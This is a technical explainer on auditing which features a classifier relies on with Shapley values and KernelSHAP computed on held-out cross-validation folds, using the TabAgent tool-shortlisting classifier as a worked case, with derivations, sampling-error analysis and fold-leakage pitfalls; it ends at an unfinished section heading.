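# Checking what a classifier relies on with Shapley values computed on held-out data

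## What it means to check which features a classifier relies on

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a loan applicant as likely or unlikely to default. Developers fit its rules to past cases rather than writing them by hand, and the rules can be accurate for reasons nobody intended. A spam filter might do well for a year because that year's spam happened to arrive at night. People who build or audit classifiers therefore want to know which parts of the input a classifier relies on.

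One common way to check which features a classifier relies on uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the payoff is one of the classifier's outputs, and the players are the input features. Each feature's share of the output is a number called its attribution. Both this approach and the software library that computes the attributions are called SHAP. Analysts often run SHAP on cases that were not used to fit the classifier, rank the features by the size of their attributions, and compare the ranking with what experts consider useful.

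### Features, labels and folds

A feature is one recorded property of a case, such as the number of links in an email. A label is the correct category for that case. Training data contain both, usually in a table with one row per case, one column per feature and one for the label. Training means searching for a rule that predicts the labels from the features. The classifier (or "model", the wider term) then applies the rule to rows that have no label yet, as in the spam detector that Google's *What is (supervised) machine learning?* uses as an example. Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 before a category, and attributions usually divide that score among the features.

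A good score on the training data is weak evidence that a classifier will predict new data well. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a guide to a widely used Python library, gives the extreme case of a model that merely repeats the labels it has seen, which would score perfectly but predict nothing useful about new rows. So developers hold some rows back for testing. In cross-validation, they split the data into, say, five parts called folds, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been held out once. Five-fold cross-validation thus produces five slightly different classifiers, and developers report their average score.

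### Use, usefulness and reasoning

Asking what a classifier relies on can mean asking any of three questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether the classifier's output changes when a feature's value changes (use). The second is how much the feature helps to predict the correct label (usefulness). The third is what steps the classifier takes to get from the features to the output (reasoning, a term used here without assuming that the steps resemble human thought).

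Suppose a spam filter receives three features: the number of links in a message, the number of underlined phrases, and whether the message arrived at night. In this mail every link is underlined and nothing else is, so the two counts are always equal. The trained filter adds 0.1 to the score for each link, up to nine links, and another 0.1 if the message arrived at night. Suppose also that in new mail the hour of arrival is unrelated to spam or links. The filter ignores the underlining count, although that count predicts spam as well as the link count does. It does use arrival at night, which doesn't help predict spam.

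A programmer could build this filter to calculate each score as a sum or to look it up in a table of twenty stored scores, one for each combination of link count and time of day. Both versions give the same score to every possible message, so comparing inputs with outputs cannot show which kind of reasoning the filter uses.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the first two questions exact by defining what makes a feature irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant when the prediction function $f$ gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only in that feature. The corresponding measure is the largest gap $|f(x)-f(x')|$ over all such pairs. In the spam filter, it is 0.9 for links, 0.1 for arrival at night and 0 for underlining. The measure does not depend on the labels or the data.

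Usefulness corresponds to what they call risk-based relevance,

$$R_j = R^*_{-j} - R^*,$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest average error that any function in a chosen class can reach with all the features, and $R^*_{-j}$ is the lowest it can reach without feature $j$. The result for the spam filter is odd at first sight, since all three features come out at zero. Take links away, and a newly trained filter would simply read the underlining. Links are indispensable to the filter that exists and dispensable to the task.

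Another measure evaluates the existing filter. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines "model reliance" as the change in a model's error when a fresh random draw replaces the values of one feature. Links would score high by this measure. Underlining and arrival at night would both score zero, because scrambling an irrelevant feature doesn't change the average error. "Reliance" in that literature therefore refers to a feature's effect on accuracy, so a model doesn't rely on a feature that it uses without benefit. Reliance is also specific to a single model. In a simulation in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), classifiers with similarly low error differed in how much they depended on the same feature.

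| Feature of the spam filter | The score responds to it | Scrambling it raises this filter's error | Dropping it raises the lowest error any filter can reach | It predicts spam by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Underlined phrases | No | No | No | Yes |
| Arrival at night | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the first column is about use. The other three are reasonable readings of "useful", and they differ on links and underlining. Raskutti and colleagues add causal relevance, meaning whether intervening on a feature would change the outcome itself. For example, underlining a phrase does not turn an honest message into spam. They treat all of these as separate scientific questions, with no single true importance that all the methods estimate.

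Whether an attribution should describe the model or the data depends on what it is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a refused loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant needs to know which features the bank's own model responds to, since changing anything else will not alter the decision. The biologist wants to find the genes that determine how a tumour responds to a drug, whichever model is used. If two genes carry nearly the same information and the model happens to use only one, the biologist would still want to test both further. Chen and colleagues call attributions suited to the applicant "true to the model" and those suited to the biologist "true to the data". An estimator that never queries the model can only be true to the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own method, which works from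 the data and the model's recorded predictions.

The features a classifier uses can easily differ from those that are informative about the label. In *AttributionLab* (2023), a neural network reached 100% accuracy on its training images using only the objects near the edge. It ignored the objects in the centre, although the researchers had designed those to be relevant to the label too. Conversely, *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) warns that a column naming 173 genes across 199 rows can receive large attributions while carrying no information.

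Experts who look at a list of features also judge it by what they themselves would attend to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this standard from faithfulness, which requires only that an attribution match the model's behaviour, even if a person would have treated the input differently.

### A case to follow: the TabAgent classifier

*TabAgent* (Levy, Shlomov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM and the Weizmann Institute, describes a check that has most of the usual parts. The paper studies software agents, programs in which a large language model carries out a task step by step by calling tools, such as a function that lists a user's recent orders. An application may offer dozens of tools, so the agent first has a language model draw up a shortlist. *TabAgent* reports that one such call to GPT-5.4 took 7.5 seconds and cost about five cents. It replaces that call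 with a small trained classifier that takes under three milliseconds.

The agent is IBM's CUGA, and the tasks come from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday applications. The shortlisting experiments cover five of these applications, which have from 17 candidate tools (SimpleNote) to 91 (Spotify).

Each row of the table pairs a situation with a candidate tool. In the paper's sample, a user's roommate wants to return an item the user ordered for them. By step 24 the agent has worked out from the messages that the item is a blender, and it now needs Amazon tools to find the order and start a return. Amazon has 66 candidate tools, so this one decision produces 66 rows. The rows share the same description of the situation but differ in the candidate, which the classifier receives as features derived from the tool's name, description and argument hints.

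The sample card has thirteen fields for the features that describe the situation. Some are short, such as the name of the application, the step number and a flag for whether this is the first shortlisting attempt. Others are prose written by the agent's components, including its current thoughts, a summary of progress and a note on what to do next. A pipeline of language models proposed these fields from logs of the agent's runs and wrote the code to extract them.

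A candidate tool is labeled correct if the agent used it in a successful run, even if another tool would also have worked. Levy and colleagues took these labels from 605 successful runs because AppWorld has no official list of the right tools for each task. A feature is therefore useful if it helps predict the source agent's choices.

The classifier is CatBoost, a program that builds gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a small flowchart of questions about the features. Training adds trees one at a time, fitting each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones, and the score comes from the sum of their outputs. Levy and colleagues used 300 rounds of training, trees at most six questions deep, and a learning rate of 0.08, which shrinks each tree's correction. For a new decision, the classifier scores every candidate and ranks them by score. When paraphrased copies of the real rows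 were added to its training data, its top nine candidates included, on average, between 92% and 100% of the tools used in the successful runs, depending on the application.

### The attribution protocol and its result

Levy and colleagues computed attributions with KernelSHAP, an estimator that finds approximate Shapley values for any model by feeding it many altered inputs. Their protocol has these parts:

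- They divided the tasks into five folds, balanced by application and by the number of correct tools per task. All rows from one task, paraphrases included, stayed in the same fold. For each fold they took the classifier trained on the other four and ran KernelSHAP on the held-out test split.
- KernelSHAP needs a background set, the rows from which it draws values for features that it treats as absent. They used 1,000 background rows, stratified by application and by deciles of the size of the correct tool set.
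- They allowed 200 "SHAP evaluations" per test task.
- They limited the altered inputs to observed values. Categorical features took values resampled from their overall frequencies in the data, and bounded numbers stayed within the range found in the training folds.
- They kept the random seeds fixed across folds.
- They took the absolute size of each attribution, averaged it for each feature, and converted the averages to percentages. In the overall figures each task counts equally, however many rows it has. This average size, which ignores whether a feature pushed the score up or down, goes by the name of mean absolute SHAP.

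Levy and colleagues list six leading features: `api_missing`, Next Action, Overall Status/Analysis, Summary of Progress, Skepticism/Non-Triviality and Coder Agent Output Analysis. The first is a true-or-false flag, and the other five are prose from the agent's running commentary on its own work. On the sample card, Next Action names the component that should run next and restates what it should look for, without naming any tool. Skepticism/Non-Triviality is a reminder to check that the blender is still within its return window.

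The application's name and the first-attempt flag form a second group, which the authors say "calibrate the decision". The user's original request (`intent`) and the description of the current sub-task (`task_description`) "remain helpful but rank below the collective workflow features". The written findings do not rank the other three fields on the card, which are the agent's thoughts, its statement of the user's goal, and the step number. The ten features they do name all describe the situation, so each has the same value for every candidate in a given decision.

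The authors compare this ranking with the ratings of three experienced annotators and with ablations, in which they removed inputs from the classifier and measured how much its performance fell. They conclude that the features experts find useful also dominate the model's decisions. An earlier version of the paper reported the same protocol and the same six leading features for a neural network of about 50 million parameters, while the current version reports them for CatBoost.

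Anyone repeating the analysis would have to guess at three points. One is what the 200 evaluations count. KernelSHAP samples coalitions, which are subsets of features that it treats as known while it treats the rest as absent. Thirteen fields alone allow 8,192 coalitions, if each field counts as one feature. The 200 may be the number of coalitions sampled for each row explained. If so, the paper does not give the number of rows explained per task. But 200 may instead be the number of rows, in which case the number of coalitions is missing. A single decision supplies at most 91 distinct rows, because the largest catalogue has 91 tools, so the authors would have had to pool at least three decisions from a Spotify task and at least twelve from a SimpleNote task.

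It is also unclear where the background rows come from. Levy and colleagues write that they fit KernelSHAP "on the test split" with a background set of 1,000 samples, which suggests but does not confirm that these are test rows. Training rows would be an ordinary choice. DIANNA's *Source code for kernelshap_tabular*, which wraps the same estimator, requires the user to supply training data as the background. The TabAgent protocol does use the training folds in one place, to set the limits on numerical values.

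The rules for altered inputs cover categories and bounded numbers, but five of the six leading features are free text. The classifier's pipeline turns text into numbers, partly by weighting words by how rare they are and partly through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to a passage. KernelSHAP could have replaced a whole passage with one from another row, or it could have altered the derived numbers one at a time, in which case the authors would have had to add up the attributions for each field. The two procedures give the classifier different inputs, and the paper does not specify which one produced the ranking.

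## How Shapley values and KernelSHAP are computed

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which have an exact formula from game theory. The formula shows why people usually estimate the values instead of computing them exactly, and where the errors in the estimates come from.

### Coalitions and the value function

The payoff to divide is the classifier's score for one row (the explained row), and the players are that row's features. The value function $v$ gives, for every coalition $S$ of features, the classifier's expected score when the features in $S$ are known and the others are absent. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions, including the empty one and the full one.

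Most classifiers cannot score a row with missing values, so the value function needs a rule for filling in the absent features. The simplest rule copies their values from one fixed reference row. KernelSHAP usually copies them from each of many background rows and averages the resulting scores. Changing the background rows or the filling rule changes the value function and therefore the attributions.

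A player can be a group of features instead of a single column. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) divides an image of 256 by 256 pixels into four blocks and treats each block as a player, which leaves only 16 coalitions. For TabAgent, the number of coalitions depends heavily on whether the players are the text fields or the individual numbers derived from them.

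As an example, take a classifier with three yes-or-no features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the score

$$f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab.$$

The classifier does not use $c$. It gives the explained row, $(1,1,1)$, a score of 0.9 and the reference row, $(0,0,0)$, a score of 0.1. The attributions have to divide the difference of 0.8. The value of a coalition is the score of the row in which its members keep their 1s and the other features are set to 0.

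| Coalition | Input to the classifier | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0.1 |
| a | (1,0,0) | 0.5 |
| b | (0,1,0) | 0.3 |
| c | (0,0,1) | 0.1 |
| a, b | (1,1,0) | 0.9 |
| a, c | (1,0,1) | 0.5 |
| b, c | (0,1,1) | 0.3 |
| a, b, c | (1,1,1) | 0.9 |

Adding $a$ raises the score by 0.4 if $b$ is absent and by 0.6 if $b$ is present. The extra 0.2 comes from the product term, an interaction that contributes only when both features are present. A rule for dividing the total of 0.8 between the features must specify how much of this 0.2 each feature gets.

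### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each player the average change in value when that player joins. The average is taken over every possible order in which the players can join one at a time.

Feature $a$ adds 0.4 in the three orders where it joins before $b$ and 0.6 in the three where it joins after, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Feature $b$ adds 0.2 or 0.4, which averages to 0.3, and $c$ never adds anything. The three attributions, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, sum to 0.8, with the interaction split equally between $a$ and $b$.

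In general, for a feature $j$ and the set $N$ of all $d$ features,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $j$. With three features, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ contains one feature and 1/3 when it contains two. The Shapley value of $a$ is therefore $\tfrac13(0.4) + \tfrac16(0.6) + \tfrac16(0.4) + \tfrac13(0.6) = 0.5$, as before.

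Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed explaining model predictions with Shapley values in 2010, according to *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025). The idea became widely known only after Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper introduced SHAP and KernelSHAP.

### Four properties and what they mean for a classifier

Shapley proved that, for a given value function, only one division satisfies four conditions, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, call efficiency, symmetry, dummy player and linearity.

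Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the whole payoff. For a classifier, they sum to the score of the explained row minus the value of the empty coalition, which is the average score over the background rows. An attribution of 0.5 therefore contributes 0.5 to this difference, in the same units as the score.

Symmetry means that two features receive equal attributions if, for every coalition that contains neither, adding one gives the same value as adding the other. If the example had coefficients of 0.3 for both $a$ and $b$, each would receive 0.4. This condition depends on the value function, so two columns that predict the label equally well can still receive very different attributions.

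A dummy player is one whose arrival never changes the value, and it receives zero. When the filling rule does not depend on the known features, any feature that the classifier does not use is a dummy, which is why Shapley values are attractive for checking what a classifier uses. However, some features that receive zero are still used. For example, the classifier uses $a$, but in the row $(0,1,1)$, compared with the same reference row, $a$ would receive zero because its value is 0 in both rows.

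Linearity means that if one model's score is the sum of two others' scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs. A program can therefore compute attributions for a sum of decision trees one tree at a time and add up the results. Linearity holds for signed attributions but not for their absolute values, on which the TabAgent ranking is based.

Lundberg and Lee restated the uniqueness result for models, using a condition called consistency. It requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another for every coalition, its attribution in the first model is no smaller. They claimed that symmetry follows from consistency and need not be assumed separately. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry restored as a condition. The correction does not change the formula or the software.

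These conditions single out one way of dividing the payoff, but only after an analyst has chosen a value function and decided what it means for a feature to be absent. They also don't determine whether to explain the score itself or its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. KernelSHAP users can attribute either. In the example, the log-odds attributions for $a$ and $b$ are about 2.62 and 1.77, a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 1.7 for the score attributions.

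### KernelSHAP turns the average into a regression

The exact formula uses the value of every coalition. There are 8,192 for TabAgent's 13 fields and over a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP therefore evaluates only some of them, in these steps:

1. Draw a coalition at random from those that are neither empty nor full.
2. Build one perturbed row for each background row. It takes the coalition's features from the explained row and the other features from the background row.
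3. Run the classifier on the perturbed rows and average their scores. The average is the value of the coalition.
4. Repeat for many coalitions.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts each coalition's value from a list of which features belong to it. The coefficients are the estimated attributions.

The regression chooses the attributions that minimise

$$\sum_{S} k(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2$$

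subject to $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$ and $\phi_0 + \sum_{j}\phi_j = v(N)$. The second constraint enforces efficiency. The weights, which give KernelSHAP its name, are

$$k(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The formula would give the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the regression must match them exactly. Among the other coalitions, the smallest and largest get the most weight. With 13 features, a coalition of one has 462 times the weight of a coalition of six. A coalition of one shows what a feature does nearly on its own, and a coalition that lacks only one feature shows what that feature adds to the rest.

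If the sum runs over all coalitions, the regression gives the exact Shapley values. Charnes and colleagues proved this in 1988 for games in general, and Lundberg and Lee applied it to models.

The three-feature example is small enough to check by hand. The weight is $2/(3 \cdot 1 \cdot 2) = 1/3$ for a coalition of one feature and $2/(3 \cdot 2 \cdot 1) = 1/3$ for a coalition of two. All six partial coalitions weigh the same, so the weights drop out. Subtract the baseline of 0.1 from each value, and use the constraint $\phi_a + \phi_b + \phi_c = 0.8$ to rewrite the sum for each pair. For instance, the fitted value for $\{b,c\}$ is $\phi_b + \phi_c = 0.8 - \phi_a$, while its actual value above the baseline is 0.2, so its error is $\phi_a - 0.6$. The total to minimise becomes

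$$(\phi_a-0.4)^2 + (\phi_a-0.6)^2 + (\phi_b-0.2)^2 + (\phi_b-0.4)^2 + 2\phi_c^2.$$

The attributions now appear in separate terms. The best $\phi_a$ is 0.5, halfway between 0.4 and 0.6. The best $\phi_b$ is 0.3, halfway between 0.2 and 0.4, and the best $\phi_c$ is 0. These are the same values as before, and they satisfy the constraint.

However, the fitted line is off by 0.1 for four of the six partial coalitions. For example, it predicts 0.6 when only $a$ is known, but the actual value is 0.5. Switching $a$ on in the reference row raises the score by 0.4, and switching it off in the explained row lowers the score by 0.6. No single change to $a$ in this example moves the score by 0.5, the attribution for $a$, although the SHAP library's documentation could suggest otherwise because it describes the attributions as coefficients of a local linear regression.

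### Errors from sampling coalitions

The regression can produce wrong attributions when KernelSHAP samples only some of the coalitions, even if every value it receives is correct. Suppose KernelSHAP draws only $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ in the example. Their values above the baseline are 0.4 and 0.2, and the regression matches both by attributing 0.4 to $a$ and 0.2 to $b$. The attributions must sum to 0.8, so the remaining 0.2 goes to $c$, which the classifier ignores. KernelSHAP's estimates can therefore violate the dummy property, which exact Shapley values satisfy.

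Paired sampling is the most common remedy. Whenever the program draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which contains the features the coalition lacks. Adding $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ to the two coalitions above gives estimates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Four coalitions that are not all paired can give worse estimates. For example, $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{c\}$ and $\{a,b\}$ give 0.48, 0.28 and 0.04.

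Sampling errors of opposite sign do not cancel in rankings by mean absolute SHAP. If the estimate for $c$ is 0.04 in one row and −0.04 in another, the signed average is zero but the mean absolute value is 0.04. Explaining more rows does not remove this error, so an unused feature can keep a positive score in the ranking. Sampling more coalitions per row reduces this error. Fixing the random seed, as Levy and colleagues did, makes the result repeatable but does not make the sampled coalitions more representative.

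The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled coalitions, so halving the error takes four times as many coalitions. Mayer and Wüthrich prove this for KernelSHAP and derive a formula for the size of the error. They tested the formula on a four-player game, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536. The formula matched the observed spread well even at 256. An analyst can estimate the quantities in the formula from the same sampled coalitions to attach a standard error to each attribution. Levy and colleagues' protocol does not include this step.

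### Why pairing works

Pairing gives the exact answer in the example because the classifier has no interaction among more than two features. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that whenever no interaction in the value function involves more than two features, $d-1$ suitably different coalitions and their complements are enough for exact Shapley values. With 13 features that would be 24 coalitions, plus the empty and full ones. Their result also provides a test for larger interactions, since the value function must contain one if different sets of paired coalitions give different attributions.

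TabAgent's classifier could well contain larger interactions. Its decision trees are up to six questions deep, so a single path through a tree can depend on six features together.

Pairing helps in that case too. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds terms for combinations of features to the regression. The paper proves that paired KernelSHAP gives the same attributions as a paired regression with a term for every pair of features, provided there are enough coalitions to fit the larger regression. The user therefore gets the benefit of the pair terms without estimating them. For 13 features, a regression with all the pair terms has 91 coefficients. Adding all the three-way terms brings this to 377, which requires more than 377 coalitions. In tests on 15 explanation problems, three-way terms improved accuracy further when there were few features. With 60 or more features, the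 regression could include only a few of these terms, and the gains were modest.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give the underlying reason. Any value function is the sum of an even part and an odd part:

$$v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},$$

where $S^c$ is the complement of $S$. In the example, $\{a\}$ has the value 0.5 and its complement $\{b,c\}$ has the value 0.3. The even part is 0.4 for both, and the odd part is 0.1 for $\{a\}$ and −0.1 for $\{b,c\}$.

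Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. If a feature $j$ joins the coalition $S$ in one order, then in the reverse order it joins all the other features outside $S$. The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement, so $j$ changes it by equal and opposite amounts in the two orders, and these changes cancel in the average. Paired sampling lets the regression fit the odd part separately, so the even part no longer adds noise.

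OddSHAP fits only odd terms and uses a boosted-tree model to choose which larger interactions to include. Its developers compared it with ten other estimators on eight problems, using about 100 coalitions per feature, and it had the best average rank. On a housing problem with 15 features, its mean squared error was $5.1 \times 10^{-7}$, against $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ for LeverageSHAP, an improved form of KernelSHAP. The gap was much smaller on a language model that classifies short film reviews, where the errors were $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $7.7 \times 10^{-5}$. If TabAgent's 200 evaluations are coalitions of 13 fields, it uses about 15 per feature. By the square-root rule, TabAgent's errors would be about two and a half times as large as at 100 per feature.

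Another option is to sample whole orders instead of single coalitions. Mayer and Wüthrich show that one order and its reverse also give exact values when interactions involve at most two features. In the example, $a$ gets 0.4 from the order $a, b, c$ and 0.6 from the reverse. When the features fall into groups that do not interact with each other, even a single order gives each group the correct total, which paired KernelSHAP does not guarantee. But a pair of orders needs about $2d$ evaluations of the value function, while a pair of coalitions needs two. In a ten-feature test, the order-based method was more accurate for the same number of samples, but KernelSHAP was more accurate after Mayer and Wüthrich adjusted for the number of evaluations.

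### Which coalitions to draw, and how many

Standard KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, so it draws very small and very large coalitions most often. With 13 features, about 35% of the draws have either one feature present or one feature absent. Leverage-score sampling spreads the draws more evenly. A leverage score measures how much one data point can influence a regression. For KernelSHAP, drawing in proportion to leverage scores means choosing a coalition size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. Coalitions with one feature present or one absent then make up about 17% of the draws. The regression reweights the draws to correct for the changed sampling probabilities.

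Musco and Witter proved a guarantee for this method in 2025, which Fumagalli and colleagues restate and apply to their larger regressions. For a regression with $d$ coefficients, it requires a number of coalitions on the order of

$$d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\epsilon\delta}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted squared error of the fitted regression over all coalitions is then at most $1+\epsilon$ times the lowest possible. This also limits the error in the attributions, because the excess error of the fit is proportional to the squared distance between the estimated and exact Shapley values. If the value function is close to a sum of separate effects, the lowest possible error is small, so the attributions must be accurate. Strong interactions raise the lowest possible error, which loosens the limit on the attribution error.

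Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, bound the error in the attributions directly. Their theorem covers a relative of KernelSHAP that averages weighted values in place of fitting a regression. If no coalition has a value larger than $C$ in size, the number of evaluations that suffices is

$$\frac{4\,d\,D^{*}C^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted Euclidean distance between the estimated and exact attribution vectors, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. $D^{*}$ stays bounded however many features there are, so the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of features, while the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature.

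The bound is little help in choosing the number of evaluations for a problem the size of TabAgent's. With 13 features, $D^{*}$ is about 5.4. For scores between 0 and 1, the formula requires about 104,000 evaluations to keep the distance below 0.1 with 95% probability, or 26,000 if one first centres the scores on zero. Evaluating all 8,192 coalitions would take less computation and leave no sampling error. The bound has to hold for the worst possible value function, and real ones usually need fewer evaluations.

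Li and colleagues also show that pairing lowers their estimator's expected squared error whenever the product of a coalition's value and its complement's value is positive on average. This condition holds for ordinary classifier scores, which are never negative, but it can fail for quantities that take both signs, such as log-odds.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that the main part of the error depends on the same two things for a wide range of estimators: how the method draws coalitions, and how well a simple stand-in function approximates the value function. KernelSHAP's stand-in is its own linear regression, so any part of the value function that the regression cannot fit adds sampling noise. They prove that this description is already accurate when the number of coalitions is only somewhat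 more than proportional to the number of features.

KernelSHAP can be made more efficient without a new estimator. Jullum and colleagues report experiments by Olsen and Jullum that combined pairing with a correction to the regression weights. The correction weights each coalition using its probability of being drawn rather than the number of times it was drawn. The combination matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% as many coalitions.

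### The cost in model calls

Each coalition requires one classifier score per background row, so the number of scores needed to explain one row is the number of coalitions times the number of background rows. TabAgent uses 1,000 background rows, so a single coalition takes 1,000 scores. Its "200 SHAP evaluations per test task" therefore cannot be 200 individual scores, which would not be enough for even one coalition.

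| Meaning of "200" | Coalitions per explained row | Explained rows per task | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions | 200 | not given | 200,000 per explained row |
| Explained rows | not given (2,074 by the SHAP library's default for 13 features) | 200 | about 415 million per task |

Levy and colleagues measured 2.7 milliseconds to score the roughly 48 candidates in an average decision. At that rate, under the first reading, explaining one row would take about 11 seconds, and explaining all the candidates in one decision would take about nine minutes. Under the second reading, the computation would take more than six hours per task. Larger batches would run faster because most of the measured time is fixed overhead. Recomputing embeddings for altered text would slow the computation.

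Judging only by the computation required, the first reading is more plausible. It also resembles the wording of the SHAP documentation, which describes `nsamples` as the number of times to re-evaluate the model "when explaining each prediction". The default is twice the number of features plus 2,048. If TabAgent's 200 is the `nsamples` value, Levy and colleagues used about a tenth of the default.

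The SHAP library chooses only some of the coalitions in such a budget at random. According to Jullum and colleagues, it includes every coalition of a given size when random draws would be expected to cover them all anyway, and samples the rest. With 13 features and a budget of 200 coalitions, it would include all 26 that have exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, and draw the other 174 at random from the remaining 8,164.

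A budget of 200 coalitions would be far too small if each number derived from the text were a separate player. With $d$ players, the regression needs at least $d-1$ suitably different coalitions to have a unique solution, and a coalition's complement doesn't count toward that minimum. One hundred pairs can therefore handle at most 101 players, and word weights and embeddings can easily have more columns than that.

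### Library defaults

The defaults can also change which features receive a nonzero attribution. Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP library's KernelSHAP has by default selected ten features for each explained row, using a form of regression that drops weak predictors. With 13 fields, at least three would receive zero in each row, whether or not the classifier used them. The dropped fields can differ from row to row, so a field may still have a positive average in the ranking, but one that is too low.

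The previous default used a statistical criterion to drop features when the sample covered less than 20% of the possible coalitions, and kept all features otherwise. For 13 features, the standard 2,074 coalitions are about 25% of the total, so all the features were kept. With 200 coalitions, the criterion would have applied. The same analysis can therefore assign zero to different features after a software update. Levy and colleagues do not specify a library version or a selection setting in their protocol. Anyone repeating the analysis with 13 features could avoid the problem by setting the number of selected features to 13.

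Pairing is not universal either. In shapiq, another Python library for Shapley values, KernelSHAP leaves it off unless the user turns it on.

### Exact values for decision trees

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, uses the structure of each decision tree to calculate Shapley values without sampling coalitions. By linearity, it can then add up the results for all the trees. It applies to boosted trees such as those in CatBoost, so it could have eliminated the sampling error in the current version of TabAgent. Unlike KernelSHAP, which works with both versions, it does not apply to the neural network in the earlier one.

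"Exact" here means exact for the value function that TreeSHAP uses. When a feature is absent, the best-known form of TreeSHAP follows both branches of every split on that feature and weights them by how many training rows went down each. KernelSHAP instead fills in the absent feature's value from background rows. Mayer and Wüthrich note that the two methods usually give different results for this reason. The difference between their results therefore measures KernelSHAP's sampling error only if the analyst uses a variant of TreeSHAP that fills in absent features from the same background rows.

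## What computing attributions on held-out folds changes

A Shapley value describes one output of one classifier for one row. A ranking of features combines many such values, so it depends on which rows the analyst explains and which classifier scored them. Using held-out folds determines both, because each row gets its attributions from a classifier that did not train on it.

### Five folds, five classifiers

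With five folds, the analyst trains five classifiers and computes Shapley values for each one on the fold left out of its training. Every row then has one set of attributions, and the analyst averages their absolute values for each feature.

In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) applied this procedure to 9,191 attempts by six AI agents to fix software problems. They described each attempt by twelve features, such as the number of steps and the share of steps with errors, and used a boosted-tree classifier to predict from these whether the attempt succeeded. They computed Shapley values only for held-out attempts, because attributions from a classifier trained on all the data could partly reflect memorisation.

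The combined result describes five classifiers, and developers usually deploy none of them. Instead, they often train a final classifier on all the rows once cross-validation gives a satisfactory score. The held-out attributions are evidence about that final classifier only to the extent that the five resemble it.

Using five classifiers also complicates comparisons between rows. Banerjee and Raichura measure how consistently an agent behaves by the average similarity between the attribution vectors of its attempts. With five folds, about four in five pairs of attempts come from different folds, so most comparisons also involve two different classifiers. The average similarity was 0.83 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.07 for an agent built on the largest Llama model. Switching classifiers is unlikely to explain so large a gap, since all six agents' attempts were divided among the same five classifiers.

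### Rows that belong in the same fold

Holding rows out achieves little if near-copies of them remain in the training data. The 66 rows for TabAgent's blender decision and their paraphrases are examples of such near-copies. If some of these were in the training folds while others were held out, the classifier could recognise the held-out rows from memorised details, which would then appear in the attributions. Levy and colleagues avoided this by keeping all rows from a task in one fold.

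Banerjee and Raichura balanced their folds by outcome but do not describe grouping them by task. Their data contain many repeated attempts at the same task. The smallest Llama agent alone made at least three attempts at each of 261 tasks. A classifier could therefore learn what attempts at a particular task tend to look like and how they tend to end, then use this to predict the outcomes of held-out attempts at that task.

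A similar problem arises in network security, where one attack can generate thousands of connection records. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, warn that random folds put records from the same attack campaign in both the training and test data. With random folds, their boosted-tree classifier detected 99.8% of attacks in one dataset. When they trained it on Monday to Thursday and tested it on Friday, it detected 8%. Friday's data also included types of attack that were rare or absent earlier in the week, so splitting campaigns across folds can explain only part of the drop.

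Information can also leak through data preparation. Bouke and colleagues fill in missing values with medians calculated from the training folds only. TabAgent's word weights must also come from the training folds only, because a word's rarity depends on which texts one counts. Tuning can leak information too if developers choose a setting such as tree depth by comparing scores on the held-out folds, because those folds then help to shape the classifier. For this case, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, recommend nested cross-validation, choosing the settings by a separate cross-validation inside each set of training folds.

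### From attributions to a ranking

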